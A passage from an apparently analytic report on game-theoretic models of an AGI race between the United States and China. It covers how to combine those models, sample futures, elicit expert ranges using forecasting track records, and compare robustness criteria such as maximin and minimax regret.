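The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is in both payoffs, so it cancels when a country compares them. Deploying first is better when:

V > I/((1 − 2S)π)

The value of AGI above which a country prefers to deploy first does not depend on D, the severity of a catastrophe. With I = 10, π = 0.5, S = 0 and D = 100, that threshold is 20, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 120. Between 20 and 120, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", each country rushes to deploy AGI even though it expects a loss. If D rises to 1,000, the lower limit stays at 20 and the upper limit rises to 1,020, so a worse catastrophe makes the region wider.

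Tan's model conflicts with the RAND model because the two make different assumptions about waiting. In Tan's comparison, if a country waits, its rival deploys an AGI that is just as likely to cause a catastrophe, so waiting protects nobody. The same is true in the RAND model when the rival accelerates, but that model also allows both countries to hold, in which case neither incurs c. Tan accepts that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, and applies the new model to a race already under way. Which model fits the United States and China depends on whether each would stop if the other did.

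In Tan's model, the chance of a safe AGI rises with time spent on research, but the comparison between leading and following holds that chance fixed. The comparison therefore leaves out the benefit both countries would get from the extra research if they both waited.

Differences in trust make the result worse. Suppose a country thinks its own AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent. With D = 100 and the other numbers unchanged, this lowers the value at which the country would deploy first from 20 to zero. In that case, the more a country fears catastrophe and distrusts its rivals, the stronger its reason to hurry.

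Tan's main remedies change the payoffs. If the loser were guaranteed about 45 percent of the value in this example, neither country would deploy until deployment benefited the two countries combined. A penalty of 2D on whoever deploys an unsafe AGI would have the same effect, but Tan concedes that nobody could put up collateral worth twice the damage from a global catastrophe.

### Sabotage and first strikes

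In the models above, countries cannot attack each other's programmes. Root adds attacks in a series of games, starting with the one-shot game of mutual sabotage. Later games introduce "wonder weapons" (destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might make possible), repeated play and preemptive strikes. Root finds that each of these strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. The last extension adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of AGI to more actors, and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. These dangers could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation.

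Adding sabotage to the RAND model shows how it can become an equilibrium. Suppose both countries hold, and each can also damage the other's project. Sabotage raises a country's chance of winning by d and costs it h, mostly through the risk of retaliation. It pays when:

d(A − B) > h

With A − B = 80 and d = 0.1, a country gains from sabotage whenever h is below 8, whether or not its rival sabotages too. If both do it, the effects on their chances cancel out and each gets 60 − h instead of 60. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but a promise to develop AI slowly would not solve it, because both countries are already holding.

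Root's finding on repeated play is at odds with the repeated game of Abraham and colleagues, in which repetition can help. In the simplest version of their game, each country picks a pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Mutual holding is stable if a country's income per round from holding exceeds its income from accelerating alone by more than:

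(g − c)(1 − p)/p

At g = 16 and c = 10, the required difference is 0.67 if p is 0.9 and 6 if p is 0.5, so restraint is easier when countries expect AGI to be far off. Wonder weapons would make restraint harder, because falling behind would be dangerous before AGI arrives. A study should therefore include both versions of repeated play instead of a single setting, and report which assumptions make them differ.

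### Putting the models on one scale

Before running these models together, an analyst has to work out which inputs they share. The variable names are an unreliable guide because the models use the same letters for different quantities. In the RAND model, c is the shared catastrophic cost and B is the second prize. In the safety contest, c is capability. In the SAFE and UNSAFE race, c is the cost of precautions and B is the final prize. Anyone who combines the code without renaming the variables will get plausible but wrong results.

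The table matches the inputs by meaning.

| Input | RAND model | Armstrong and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Roussel and colleagues | Tan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of winning over losing | A − B | Enmity, e | Final prize | W | (1 − 2S)V |
| What less safety buys | Extra chance of winning, 0.5 − x | A higher score | Speed, v | A higher chance of winning | Earlier deployment |
| Harm if things go wrong | c | Loss of all value | Loss of the developer's own gains | K | D |
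| Initial lead | None | Difference in capability | None | Δ | None |

A version with sabotage needs at least two more inputs, for what an attack achieves and what it costs the attacker.

Parameters matched by meaning can still have different values. Suppose A = 100, B = 20, and the loss from losing control is three times the value of the first prize. In the moratorium game a catastrophe also destroys the prizes, so the country that wins a mutual race has an expected loss of 0.15 × (100 + 300) = 60, and the loser 0.15 × (20 + 300) = 48. The RAND model has only one c for both countries, and setting it to 54 gives the right average payoff when both race but misstates each country's loss.

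The analyst must also translate each policy into the terms of each model. American chip controls, for example, would increase the US lead over China. In the safety contest with public capabilities and e = 1, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the winner's safety level from 20 to 50 percent. In the moratorium game, a larger lead can turn Trust into Subversion. The basic RAND model cannot represent chip controls because its countries are identical. The analyst must either give each country its own chance of winning or report that the model cannot test this policy.

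The models' outputs are just as varied. The safety contest gives a probability of disaster, Han's race gives the share of developers who follow each strategy, and Tan's model gives the value at which countries deploy. Analysts have to convert these into the measures that officials chose when they framed the decision. In the moratorium game at K = 3, for example, two evenly matched states face no risk of catastrophe if both pause and a 15 percent risk if both race. With a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner pauses and still wins about 62 percent of the time, so the risk is 38 percent of 15 percent, or about 6 percent. Chip controls that create this lead therefore raise the risk if the states would otherwise have paused and lower it if they would have raced, which is not clear from the world's name, Subversion.

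Some models will not include every measure. The safety contest, for example, leaves out war, so analysts should leave its cell for war risk empty in the results. Entering a zero would make policies look safer only because the model leaves war out.

Analysts also should not compare the probability of disaster across models that set the danger differently. A mutual race carries a 67 percent chance of disaster in one row of the safety contest and 15 percent in the moratorium game. The gap comes from what each model assumes will happen without precautions, so it is not a finding about racing. Comparing policies within each model avoids most of this problem.

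### Sampling the futures

The analyst next chooses which futures to test. Testing every combination of inputs soon becomes impractical, because ten inputs with five values each make almost ten million combinations. Random draws leave gaps and clusters when the sample is small. Latin hypercube sampling is a common compromise. For a sample of N futures, the analyst divides the range of each input into N slices of equal probability, takes one value from each slice, and combines the values of the different inputs at random, using each value once.

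The running example can show how this works. Its ensemble uses the one-shot RAND model and varies three quantities:

- 0.5 − x, the extra chance of winning from accelerating, runs from 0.05 to 0.4.
- A − B, the gap between first and second prize, runs from 10 to 100.
- c, the shared cost, runs from 0 to 50.

All three are uniform, so every value in the range is equally likely, and independent, so one value gives no information about the others. For a sample of five, each range has five slices. Taking the middle of each slice and shuffling the values within each range could give these futures.

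| Future | 0.5 − x | A − B | g | c | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.085 | 73 | 6.2 | 15 | c |
| 2 | 0.155 | 19 | 2.9 | 45 | c |
| 3 | 0.225 | 91 | 20.5 | 5 | g |
| 4 | 0.295 | 37 | 10.9 | 25 | c |
| 5 | 0.365 | 55 | 20.1 | 35 | c |

Only Future 3 is a prisoner's dilemma, so the share in this sample is 20 percent. The exact share for this ensemble is easy to calculate, so an analyst can use it to check the computer's answer. If g is fixed at 16, as in the original example, c is below g in 16/50, or 32 percent, of futures, because c is uniform between 0 and 50. The same rule, g/50, works for every g in the ensemble because g never exceeds 0.4 × 100 = 40, which is less than 50. The overall share is therefore the average value of g divided by 50.

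Because the inputs are independent, the average of g is the average of 0.5 − x multiplied by the average of A − B:

0.225 × 55 = 12.375

Dividing by 50 gives 24.75 percent, the share of assumed futures in which g exceeds c. This is not the probability that the real race is a prisoner's dilemma.

Both assumptions about the inputs can be challenged. Abraham and colleagues point out that rewards and dangers may be linked, since an AGI powerful enough to be a great prize might also be more dangerous. An analyst who believes this should sample A − B and c jointly. The range of c also leaves out some serious possibilities. It stops at 50, and a loss of control three times as bad as the first prize is good corresponds to 54, so an analyst can learn almost nothing about extinction from the ensemble.

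Latin hypercube sampling guarantees good coverage of each input separately, but not of every combination. In the sample of five, no future has both a high g and a very high c. If a policy might fail only in a small part of the ensemble, the analyst needs a larger sample or extra runs there. Most of these models consist of short formulas, so an ordinary computer can manage the 1.2 million evaluations needed to test 24 policies in 10,000 futures under five structures. Han's population model takes more computation because the program has to calculate how strategies spread.

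Shared inputs should have the same values in every structure. Future 1 then has the same prize gap and shared cost in every model, so a difference in the result must come from the structure or from inputs that only one structure has. The EMA Workbench, an open-source Python library for exploratory modeling, is designed for this kind of work. *Contributing to health system resilience during pandemics via purchasing and supply strategies* used it to look for policies that limit shortages of ventilators and protective equipment.

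### Why the average misleads

Pooling all the runs into one number would hide how much the RAND model's results over the running ensemble change when the rival is certain to accelerate. If the countries are undecided, then in 24.75 percent of futures accelerating is better whatever the rival does. If the rival is certain to accelerate, as in a race already under way, accelerating is better in 100 percent of futures, because g is always positive.

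Pooling equal numbers of runs from each structure gives about 62 percent, a figure that neither structure produces and that describes no race anyone has proposed. If a second team publishes another model of a race already under way and the analyst adds it, the pooled figure rises to about 75 percent. The extra 13 points come from having more papers on one side of the argument, not from any change in the world or in anyone's knowledge of China.

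The average also hides the most useful result, that the answer depends on whether the rival would stop if the United States did. Intelligence agencies can look for evidence of whether it would, but they can do little with a figure of 62 percent.

*Computational modelling for decision-making* notes that disagreement between related models can show that the choice of model is crucial. It cites weather forecasting as a field that widely uses several models or runs together. But forecasters learn within days how well each model did and can weight it accordingly. Race models have no such record, so weighting them equally is only a convention.

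A study should therefore first report the results for each model structure, along with the assumption that distinguishes the structures. If officials still want a pooled figure, the analyst should publish the weights and show how much the figure changes under different weights.

### Models with a common ancestor

Agreement among these models is weaker evidence than agreement among independent models would be, because they are closely related. Roussel and colleagues took their capability gap and winner's advantage partly from Armstrong and colleagues, and they credit Abraham and colleagues with bringing two earlier views of the race into one model. Han and colleagues cite the safety contest too, and Cimpeanu and colleagues reused Han's payoffs. Tan thanks two of the RAND model's authors for comments. Researchers can cite an earlier model without copying it, but the more assumptions two models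 share, the less their agreement adds.

Prize-sharing is a good test because support for it looks very broad. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied a pledge by AI firms to donate much of any enormous future profit to good causes. They added it to the safety contest and found that it makes firms more careful. If firms value the donations as highly as their own profits, pledging half has the same effect on their behaviour as cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5. For two firms with public capabilities and μ = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 42 percent.

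Those percentages match the earlier table because the model is the same, with a smaller e. Bova and colleagues say that they inherit its assumptions. Their paper adds a great deal about whether firms would want to sign such a pledge, but it is not independent evidence that narrowing the gap between winning and losing makes a race safer.

A smaller gap helps in the RAND model, the moratorium game and Tan's model, which are less closely related. But in all three, countries race because winning is worth more than losing, and any model built on that assumption will tend to favour prize-sharing. A better test would use a government that races for another reason. Roussel and colleagues mention that US leaders also compete in elections every four years, which may reward decisions that make little sense for the country in the long run. A president who accelerates to look strong before an election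 might not slow down even if the loser of the race were promised 45 percent of the proceeds.

Agreement between models is stronger evidence when different mechanisms produce it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. This result is close to Tan's suicide region, but it comes from how firms spend their resources rather than from comparing deploying first with following. The model would make a good sixth structure for a study that includes companies.

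Modelers can also test shared assumptions by changing them in every model at once. The safety contest, the moratorium game, Tan's model and the RAND model all end when the first competitor succeeds. As Roussel and colleagues acknowledge, a country that loses might still build its own system, with its own chance of disaster. If that happened, a pause that looks safe in all four models could fail in all four for the same reason, and adding a fifth model that ends at the same point would not reveal the problem.

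## Bounding parameters with expert judgement

The ranges in the running ensemble (0.05 to 0.4 for 0.5 − x, 10 to 100 for A − B, and 0 to 50 for c) are illustrative. A real study must justify both ends of each range, and because no race to AGI has finished, most of the justification has to come from experts. Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining, scoring and combining experts' numerical judgements. Engineers and scientists have long used it for quantities they cannot measure soon enough, such as the failure rate of a reactor component.

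### Turning an input into a question

The first step is to define something that an observer could in principle check. "How much does coming first matter?" fails that test, as does any question about "AGI" that leaves the term undefined. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a specific definition, counting a commercial system as AGI if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

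Small differences in wording can change experts' answers a lot. RAND's forecasting review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describes a 2023 survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises a question that asked experts about other people's views. Someone who is 90 percent sure of fast progress but expects only 60 percent of a panel to report it should answer 60 percent, so it would be a mistake to read that answer as the chance of fast progress.

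In the RAND race model, x is a probability of winning, so the result of a single race would not reveal it. Instead of asking for x directly, analysts can ask experts how many months accelerating would save and convert the answers into a chance of winning.

The next step is to choose experts who disagree. Ten engineers from one laboratory may give a narrow range because they share the same assumptions. A panel on x would need people who build AI systems, people who study Chinese industry, and some who doubt that speed matters much. Each expert then gives percentiles, usually the 5th, 50th and 95th. The expert thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the true value is below the 5th percentile, and a 5 percent chance that it is above the 95th.

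Most protocols then let the experts talk, because one of them may know something the others don't. In SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework), experts first write down their own judgements. A facilitator then leads a discussion, and the group agrees on one distribution that an impartial observer might hold after hearing it. IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) includes a similar discussion, but the experts then revise their estimates privately and the analyst averages them. IDEA suits a race study better because it preserves disagreement that a consensus reached in an afternoon would probably hide. RAND's review cites a tournament on existential risk in which specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion.

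### Scoring and combining two experts

The simplest way to combine experts' judgements is equal weighting, which averages their distributions. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. These are questions from the same field whose answers the experts don't know, but the analyst knows or will soon learn.

The model gives each expert two scores. The calibration score tests whether true values fall where the expert's quantiles imply: 5 percent below the lowest quantile, 45 percent in each of the two middle intervals, and 5 percent above the highest. Call these expected shares p and the observed shares f. For N seed questions, the analyst calculates:

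D = 2N × Σ f ln(f/p)

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. It comes from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score is higher for narrower intervals. If r is the share of the permitted range that each interval covers, the score for one question is Σ p ln(p/r), and the analyst averages it over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Analysts often set the weight to zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off such as 0.05.

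Two hypothetical experts answer ten seed questions, each rescaled so that answers run from 0 to 100. Both always give a median of 50.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 95th percentile | 40 to 60 | 20 to 80 |
| True values in each interval, from lowest to highest | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0, 5, 4, 1 |
| Calibration | 0.101 | 0.683 |
| Information | 1.146 | 0.226 |
| Weight | 43% | 57% |

Expert 1's intervals should have missed once out of ten times but missed four times, while Expert 2's missed once. Expert 1 still gets almost half the weight because their intervals are a third as wide as Expert 2's.

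Suppose the same experts judge 0.5 − x, the extra chance of winning from accelerating. To combine their judgements, the analyst spreads each expert's probability evenly between adjacent quantiles and, following Cooke's usual practice, extends the overall range by a tenth at each end.

| Range for 0.5 − x | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
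| Expert 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Combined with Cooke's weights | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Combined with equal weights | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The choice of weights hardly affects the ends of the range, but it moves the median from 0.26 to 0.30. That matters if someone uses the median to choose a policy. With A − B = 80 and c = 20, the game changes from a coordination game to a prisoner's dilemma when 0.5 − x rises above 0.25. Expert 2's median is well below that point, and Expert 1's is well above it. The Cooke median is just above it, so a policy based on it would assume a prisoner's dilemma by a margin that neither expert would defend.

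Scoring can also make the range too narrow. If the true answer to one more seed question had been above Expert 1's interval, Expert 1's calibration score would have fallen to 0.014, below the cut-off. Only Expert 2 would have remained, and the upper end of the range would have dropped from 0.39 to 0.30. That would have removed all the futures in which accelerating helps most, because of one question about something else. The running example avoids this by using the full span of both experts' answers, 0.05 to 0.4.

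### Where a 15 percent risk comes from

The 15 percent risk of catastrophe in the moratorium game shows what can happen without such a procedure. Roussel and colleagues, who enter it as a safety level s of 0.85, call the figure evidence-based and support it with three survey results:

- Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent.
- In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51.4 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question.
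- An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom found a 31 percent chance of "bad or extremely bad" outcomes.

None of these results is 15 percent, and no formula derives that figure from them. The second result implies that about half or more of the researchers put the risk below 10 percent. The surveys asked about different events, and none asked for the chance of catastrophe if a state wins by racing. Roussel and colleagues warn that such studies face serious model uncertainty, but they use only the 15 percent value in their results.

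Their formulas make it easy to try others. For two evenly matched states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these are the costs of losing control (K) at which a state starts to pause:

- If its rival pauses: K = (1 − e^(−(1−s)/σ)) / (2(1 − s)) − 1
- Even if its rival races: K = s(e^((1−s)/σ) − 1) / (2(1 − s)) − 1

| Risk if the winner raced (1 − s) | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races | Result at K = 2 |
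|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 | Race only |
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.7 | Race only |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 | Pause possible |
| 31% | 0.5 | 22.6 | Pause possible |

At K = 2, an agreement to pause is stable at the published figure but not at 10 percent, which is just as easy to defend using the surveys.

In the third column, oddly, the riskier racing is, the higher the cost must be before a state with a racing rival will pause. This happens because 1 − s also sets how much speed racing adds, so a more dangerous race is automatically a faster one. Surveys about extinction contain no evidence on that link. An analyst should split the input into risk and speed and ask experts about each separately.

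### How AI forecasts have fared

Ranges based on expert forecasts should reflect how wrong they have been. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of such forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

The largest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem comparable to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. He had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had also forecast a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath,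 a benchmark of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 percent by September. Three of his five formal forecasts were inside his intervals, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

Todd attributes his early errors to averaging two trends. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would stay on a faster trend that had begun in 2024 or return to the older one, and he often forecast a point halfway between them. Progress followed the faster trend. Neither trend had supported the halfway forecast, and modelers who average race structures run into the same problem.

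The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had a similar experience in 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel as a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. In a wave that opened on 20 April, panelists forecast the longest software task AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, up from a starting point of 1.5. The institute acknowledged that the evaluator METR reported a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Its earlier post, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, reports that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

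Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were close on most benchmarks. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. An older analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on the site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

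Forecasts of AGI's arrival have no accuracy scores because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, none has resolved. The paper adds that skill on short-term, well-defined questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. It cites an analysis of 95 predictions in which experts' dates were "indistinguishable" from those of non-experts. It rates the general shift towards earlier dates as a robust signal and specific dates as a weak one.

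### How wide the ranges should be

These results are a reason not to use the middle of an expert panel's estimates as the range. One example is the wait for AGI, which matters in the repeated version of the RAND game. If the average wait is n years and each round lasts a year, holding must bring in an extra (g − c)/(n − 1) of income per year to keep mutual holding stable.

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's April wave gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065, assuming that it arrives this century. That is a wait of 13 to 39 years. RAND's review reports that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI laboratories, expected AGI within one to four years. With g = 16 and c = 10, the waits give these results:

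| Average wait for AGI | Extra yearly income needed from holding |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 |
| 4 years | 2 |
| 13 years | 0.5 |
| 39 years | 0.16 |

An analyst who used only 13 to 39 years would find restraint fairly easy to sustain, but would have left out the company leaders, whose recent forecasts Todd found most accurate. That record is a good reason to include their dates in the range, although it doesn't prove them right about AGI and they have a commercial interest in short timelines.

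A reasonable rule is to start with the lowest and highest values that any credible expert defends, then extend the range in the direction of past errors. Experts have tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress, so that range should extend towards faster progress. Errors about economic effects have been less one-sided, so moving that whole range upwards would be a mistake. Ranges should also widen with the time horizon, because one-year forecasts have been much more accurate than forecasts of distant breakthroughs. A median can conceal wide disagreement. In a 2025 survey cited in RAND's review, one quarter of experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30 percent.

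In exploratory modeling, a range that is too narrow does more damage than one that is too wide, because no run will cover the values it leaves out. A range that is too wide requires some extra runs, and analysts can examine the doubtful part separately.

### Why good seed questions are scarce

Cooke's method works best when experts can be tested on many similar questions whose answers can be checked. Very few such questions exist for A − B, the gain from coming first rather than second. Past technology races could supply some, but they are rare, and experts already know the famous ones. Anyone who studies arms races knows that the Soviet Union tested a nuclear weapon four years after the United States, so asking about that gap would test memory rather than judgement.

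Analysts could test experts with questions that will resolve soon, such as how many months a Chinese laboratory will need to match the best American model on a given benchmark. These questions help assess how easy it is to catch up, which affects B, but they do not test whether an expert can judge how much power a country loses by getting AGI six months late.

Skill at forecasting AI's technical progress may not transfer to forecasting its politics. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews a well-known set of predictions about AI up to 2026 and finds that the technical ones mostly held up but the political and geopolitical ones mostly did not. Weighting experts by their answers to seed questions about benchmarks would therefore favor those who understand benchmarks, even when the input is about relations between states. RAND's review finds no empirical basis for deciding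 how much weight to give AI specialists relative to skilled general forecasters.

The seed questions may also not be independent of one another. Cooke's calibration score treats each one as a separate test, but a single trend can drive scores on ten benchmarks at once. An expert who guessed that one trend correctly could look well calibrated on all ten.

AI forecasters could make elicitation much cheaper. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. We don't yet know how well AI forecasters do on conditional questions. Most inputs to a race model are conditional, because they concern what would happen if one country held and the other accelerated. Only one combination of choices will occur, so nobody will be able to score the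 forecasts about the others.

### Bounds rather than probabilities

Without good seed questions, an elicited range is evidence of which values experts take seriously, but only weak evidence of how likely each value is. The Forecasting Research Institute's latest results on risk show how much can go wrong when an analyst ignores this difference.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, under slow and under rapid AI progress. The difference between the median answers could serve as a rough estimate of the risk that acceleration adds. To convert this difference into c, we can assume that a catastrophe causes each country an average loss of 360, which is the loss used to calculate the earlier value of 54 (15 percent of 360).

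| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference | Implied c | Game at g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 points | 3.3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 14.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 points | 28.8 | Coordination game |

The same experts' answers to one survey support either game, depending on the end date. The conversion is also rough, because a world with rapid progress differs from a slow one in many ways besides one government's decision to accelerate, and because the survey's definition excludes a permanent loss of control that kills few people. The figure of 360 is also a value judgement, which no expert on AI can supply.

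The panel's next wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covers benefits such as longer lives and greater wealth. Because those benefits could raise both A and B, the difference between them is still unknown, and the gap on the prize side remains.

Treating c as uniform between two bounds can mislead too. If an analyst raised its upper bound in the running ensemble from 50 to 100 to cover worse catastrophes, the share of futures in which g exceeds c would fall from 24.75 to about 12.4 percent, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI. The game would still change at c = g.

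With g = 16 and a loss of 360 from a catastrophe, that point is an added risk of about 4.4 percentage points. If every credible expert's range were above it, the weights would not matter. The survey figures fall on both sides of it, so a policy has to be tested against values on both sides.

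## Choosing a standard of robustness

Analysts who run every policy through every future get a large table of payoffs, and they need a rule for ranking the policies. "Robust" could mean the policy with the best worst case, the one officials would regret least, or the one that is good enough in the most futures, and these can be three different policies.

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) breaks such rules into three choices for the analyst: what to record in each future (the payoff, the regret, or whether the policy passes a threshold), which futures to look at, and how to combine the results into one number.

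### Five criteria

Let u(a, f) be the payoff of policy a in future f. Regret is then:

R(a, f) = (the highest payoff of any policy in f) − u(a, f)

| Criterion | Choose the policy with | Attitude to risk | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | the largest value of min u(a, f) over all futures | Very cautious: only the worst future counts | The list of possible futures |
| Minimax regret | the smallest value of max R(a, f) over all futures | Very cautious, about missed gains as well as losses | The list of futures and all the policies worth comparing |
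| Satisficing | the largest share of futures in which u(a, f) ≥ t | Depends on the threshold t | A threshold and a way to count futures |
| Mean with a penalty for spread | the largest value of mean − λ × standard deviation | Depends on the penalty λ | A weight for every future |
| Info-gap | the largest α such that u(a, f) ≥ t in every future within distance α of a best estimate | Depends on t | A best estimate and a measure of distance |

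Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, offers maximin and minimax regret to planners who cannot defend any probabilities, because neither criterion needs them. Maximin counts in full any loss that no policy could have prevented, while minimax regret leaves it out because the loss lowers the best available payoff too.

Satisficing suits decisions with hard limits. McPhail and colleagues give the example of a city that must not run out of water. They prefer to measure regret when the worry is overspending on something that turns out to be unnecessary.

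Info-gap is the hardest of the five to justify here. It measures how wrong a best estimate can be before a policy fails, and under deep uncertainty there may be no estimate good enough to start from. McPhail and colleagues left info-gap out of their comparison for that reason and because it assumes that uncertainty grows at the same rate for every input.

### One ensemble, two answers

With B fixed at 20, A runs from 30 to 120 in the running ensemble. China's move is treated as unknown, so every combination of inputs appears once with China holding and once with China accelerating. The payoffs of Abraham and colleagues then give these extremes for the United States.

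| Result | A − B | x | c | China | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst payoff from holding: −29 | 10 | 0.10 | 50 | Accelerates | 20 + 0.10 × 10 − 50 |
| Worst payoff from accelerating: −25 | 10 | Any | 50 | Accelerates | 20 + 0.5 × 10 − 50 |
| Largest regret from holding: 40 | 100 | 0.10 | Any | Accelerates | 0.4 × 100 |
| Largest regret from accelerating: 49.5 | 10 | 0.45 | 50 | Holds | 50 − 0.05 × 10 |

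Maximin favors accelerate, because its worst outcome of −25 is better than −29. Minimax regret favors hold, because its largest regret of 40 is less than 49.5. Both calculations use the same model and ranges, so the same ensemble supports both policies.

Maximin recommends the riskier policy here, which looks odd for such a cautious rule. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate-economy models, describes worst-case decisions as often too conservative. But in both worst cases China accelerates and the United States loses the full 50, so the riskier policy scores higher only because it offers a slightly better chance at a small prize, worth 4 points. Raising the upper limit of c would lower both worst payoffs equally, so maximin would recommend the same policy however great the danger.

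The other criteria split as well.

| Criterion | Hold | Accelerate | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of futures with a prize of at least 50 and a shared cost of at most 5 | 23% | 5% | Hold |
| Mean payoff | 28.8 | 28.7 | Hold, barely |
| Mean minus half the standard deviation | 16.7 | 17.2 | Accelerate |
| Info-gap, if China is sure to hold | 78% | 31% | Hold |
| Info-gap, if China could do either | 9% | 26% | Accelerate |

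The first row uses the thresholds officials set when they framed the decision. Hold passes mostly in futures where China also holds, since the shared cost is then zero. If officials accepted a cost above about 22, accelerate would pass more often.

The two policies have almost the same mean payoff, and any penalty λ above about 0.11 reverses their order. The penalty works against hold partly because hold does so well when China also holds, with an average payoff of 47.5 in those futures and 10.1 in the rest. McPhail and colleagues note that unusually good outcomes increase variance just as unusually bad ones do.

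The info-gap rows start from the original example (A = 100, x = 0.3, c = 10) and require a payoff of at least 25. The percentages show how far all three inputs can move, as a share of their ranges, before the policy's payoff could fall below 25.

Robustness criteria conflict more often in some problems than in others. McPhail and colleagues compared pairs of options in three water-management cases and counted how often two criteria ranked a pair the same way. Maximin and minimax regret agreed on 89 to 98 percent of pairs in the two flood and reservoir cases, but on only 46 percent for Adelaide's water supply. Many of Adelaide's 72 options never met demand in their worst future, so maximin scored them all equally. Models of an AI race could easily produce the same result, because a rival's reckless project can make every policy fail in its worst future.

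### Several goals without a single score

All of these calculations except the satisficing shares use a payoff that combines the prize and the shared cost. Many-objective robust decision-making evaluates each goal separately. Analysts look for the trade-off set, or Pareto set, which contains the policies that no other policy beats on one goal without doing worse on another. They then test each of these policies over the ensemble and show officials what they would give up by choosing one over another.

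Suppose investing in security takes 3 points off the prize and 4 points off any shared cost. The table below compares four policies using the original inputs. Each cell gives the result if China holds, then the result if it accelerates.

| Policy | Prize | Shared cost | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 60, 44 | 0, 10 | 60, 34 |
| Hold and invest | 57, 41 | 0, 6 | 57, 35 |
| Accelerate | 76, 60 | 10, 10 | 66, 50 |
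| Accelerate and invest | 73, 57 | 6, 6 | 67, 51 |

On the single score, accelerating and investing beats every other policy whatever China does, which would settle the choice. When the goals are scored separately, none of the four policies is dominated. Officials can see that only the two holding policies avoid the shared cost if China holds, and they may give this more weight than it has in the single score. A half-funded acceleration with prizes of 70 and 55 and costs of 10 would be dominated, because full acceleration does better on the prize and no worse on cost.

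Shavazipour and Stewart (2023) developed a method for planning in several stages under deep uncertainty that applies the same test to every goal in every future. A policy stays in the set unless another improves some goal in some future and worsens none in any future. The method also lets officials set a different target for each future, such as a prize of 50 if China holds and 40 if it accelerates. With four goals and 10,000 futures, though, a policy would be eliminated only if it lost or tied all 40,000 comparisons with another policy, and hardly any would. It is more practical to summarise each goal over the ensemble using one of the five criteria, then compare policies on the four summaries.

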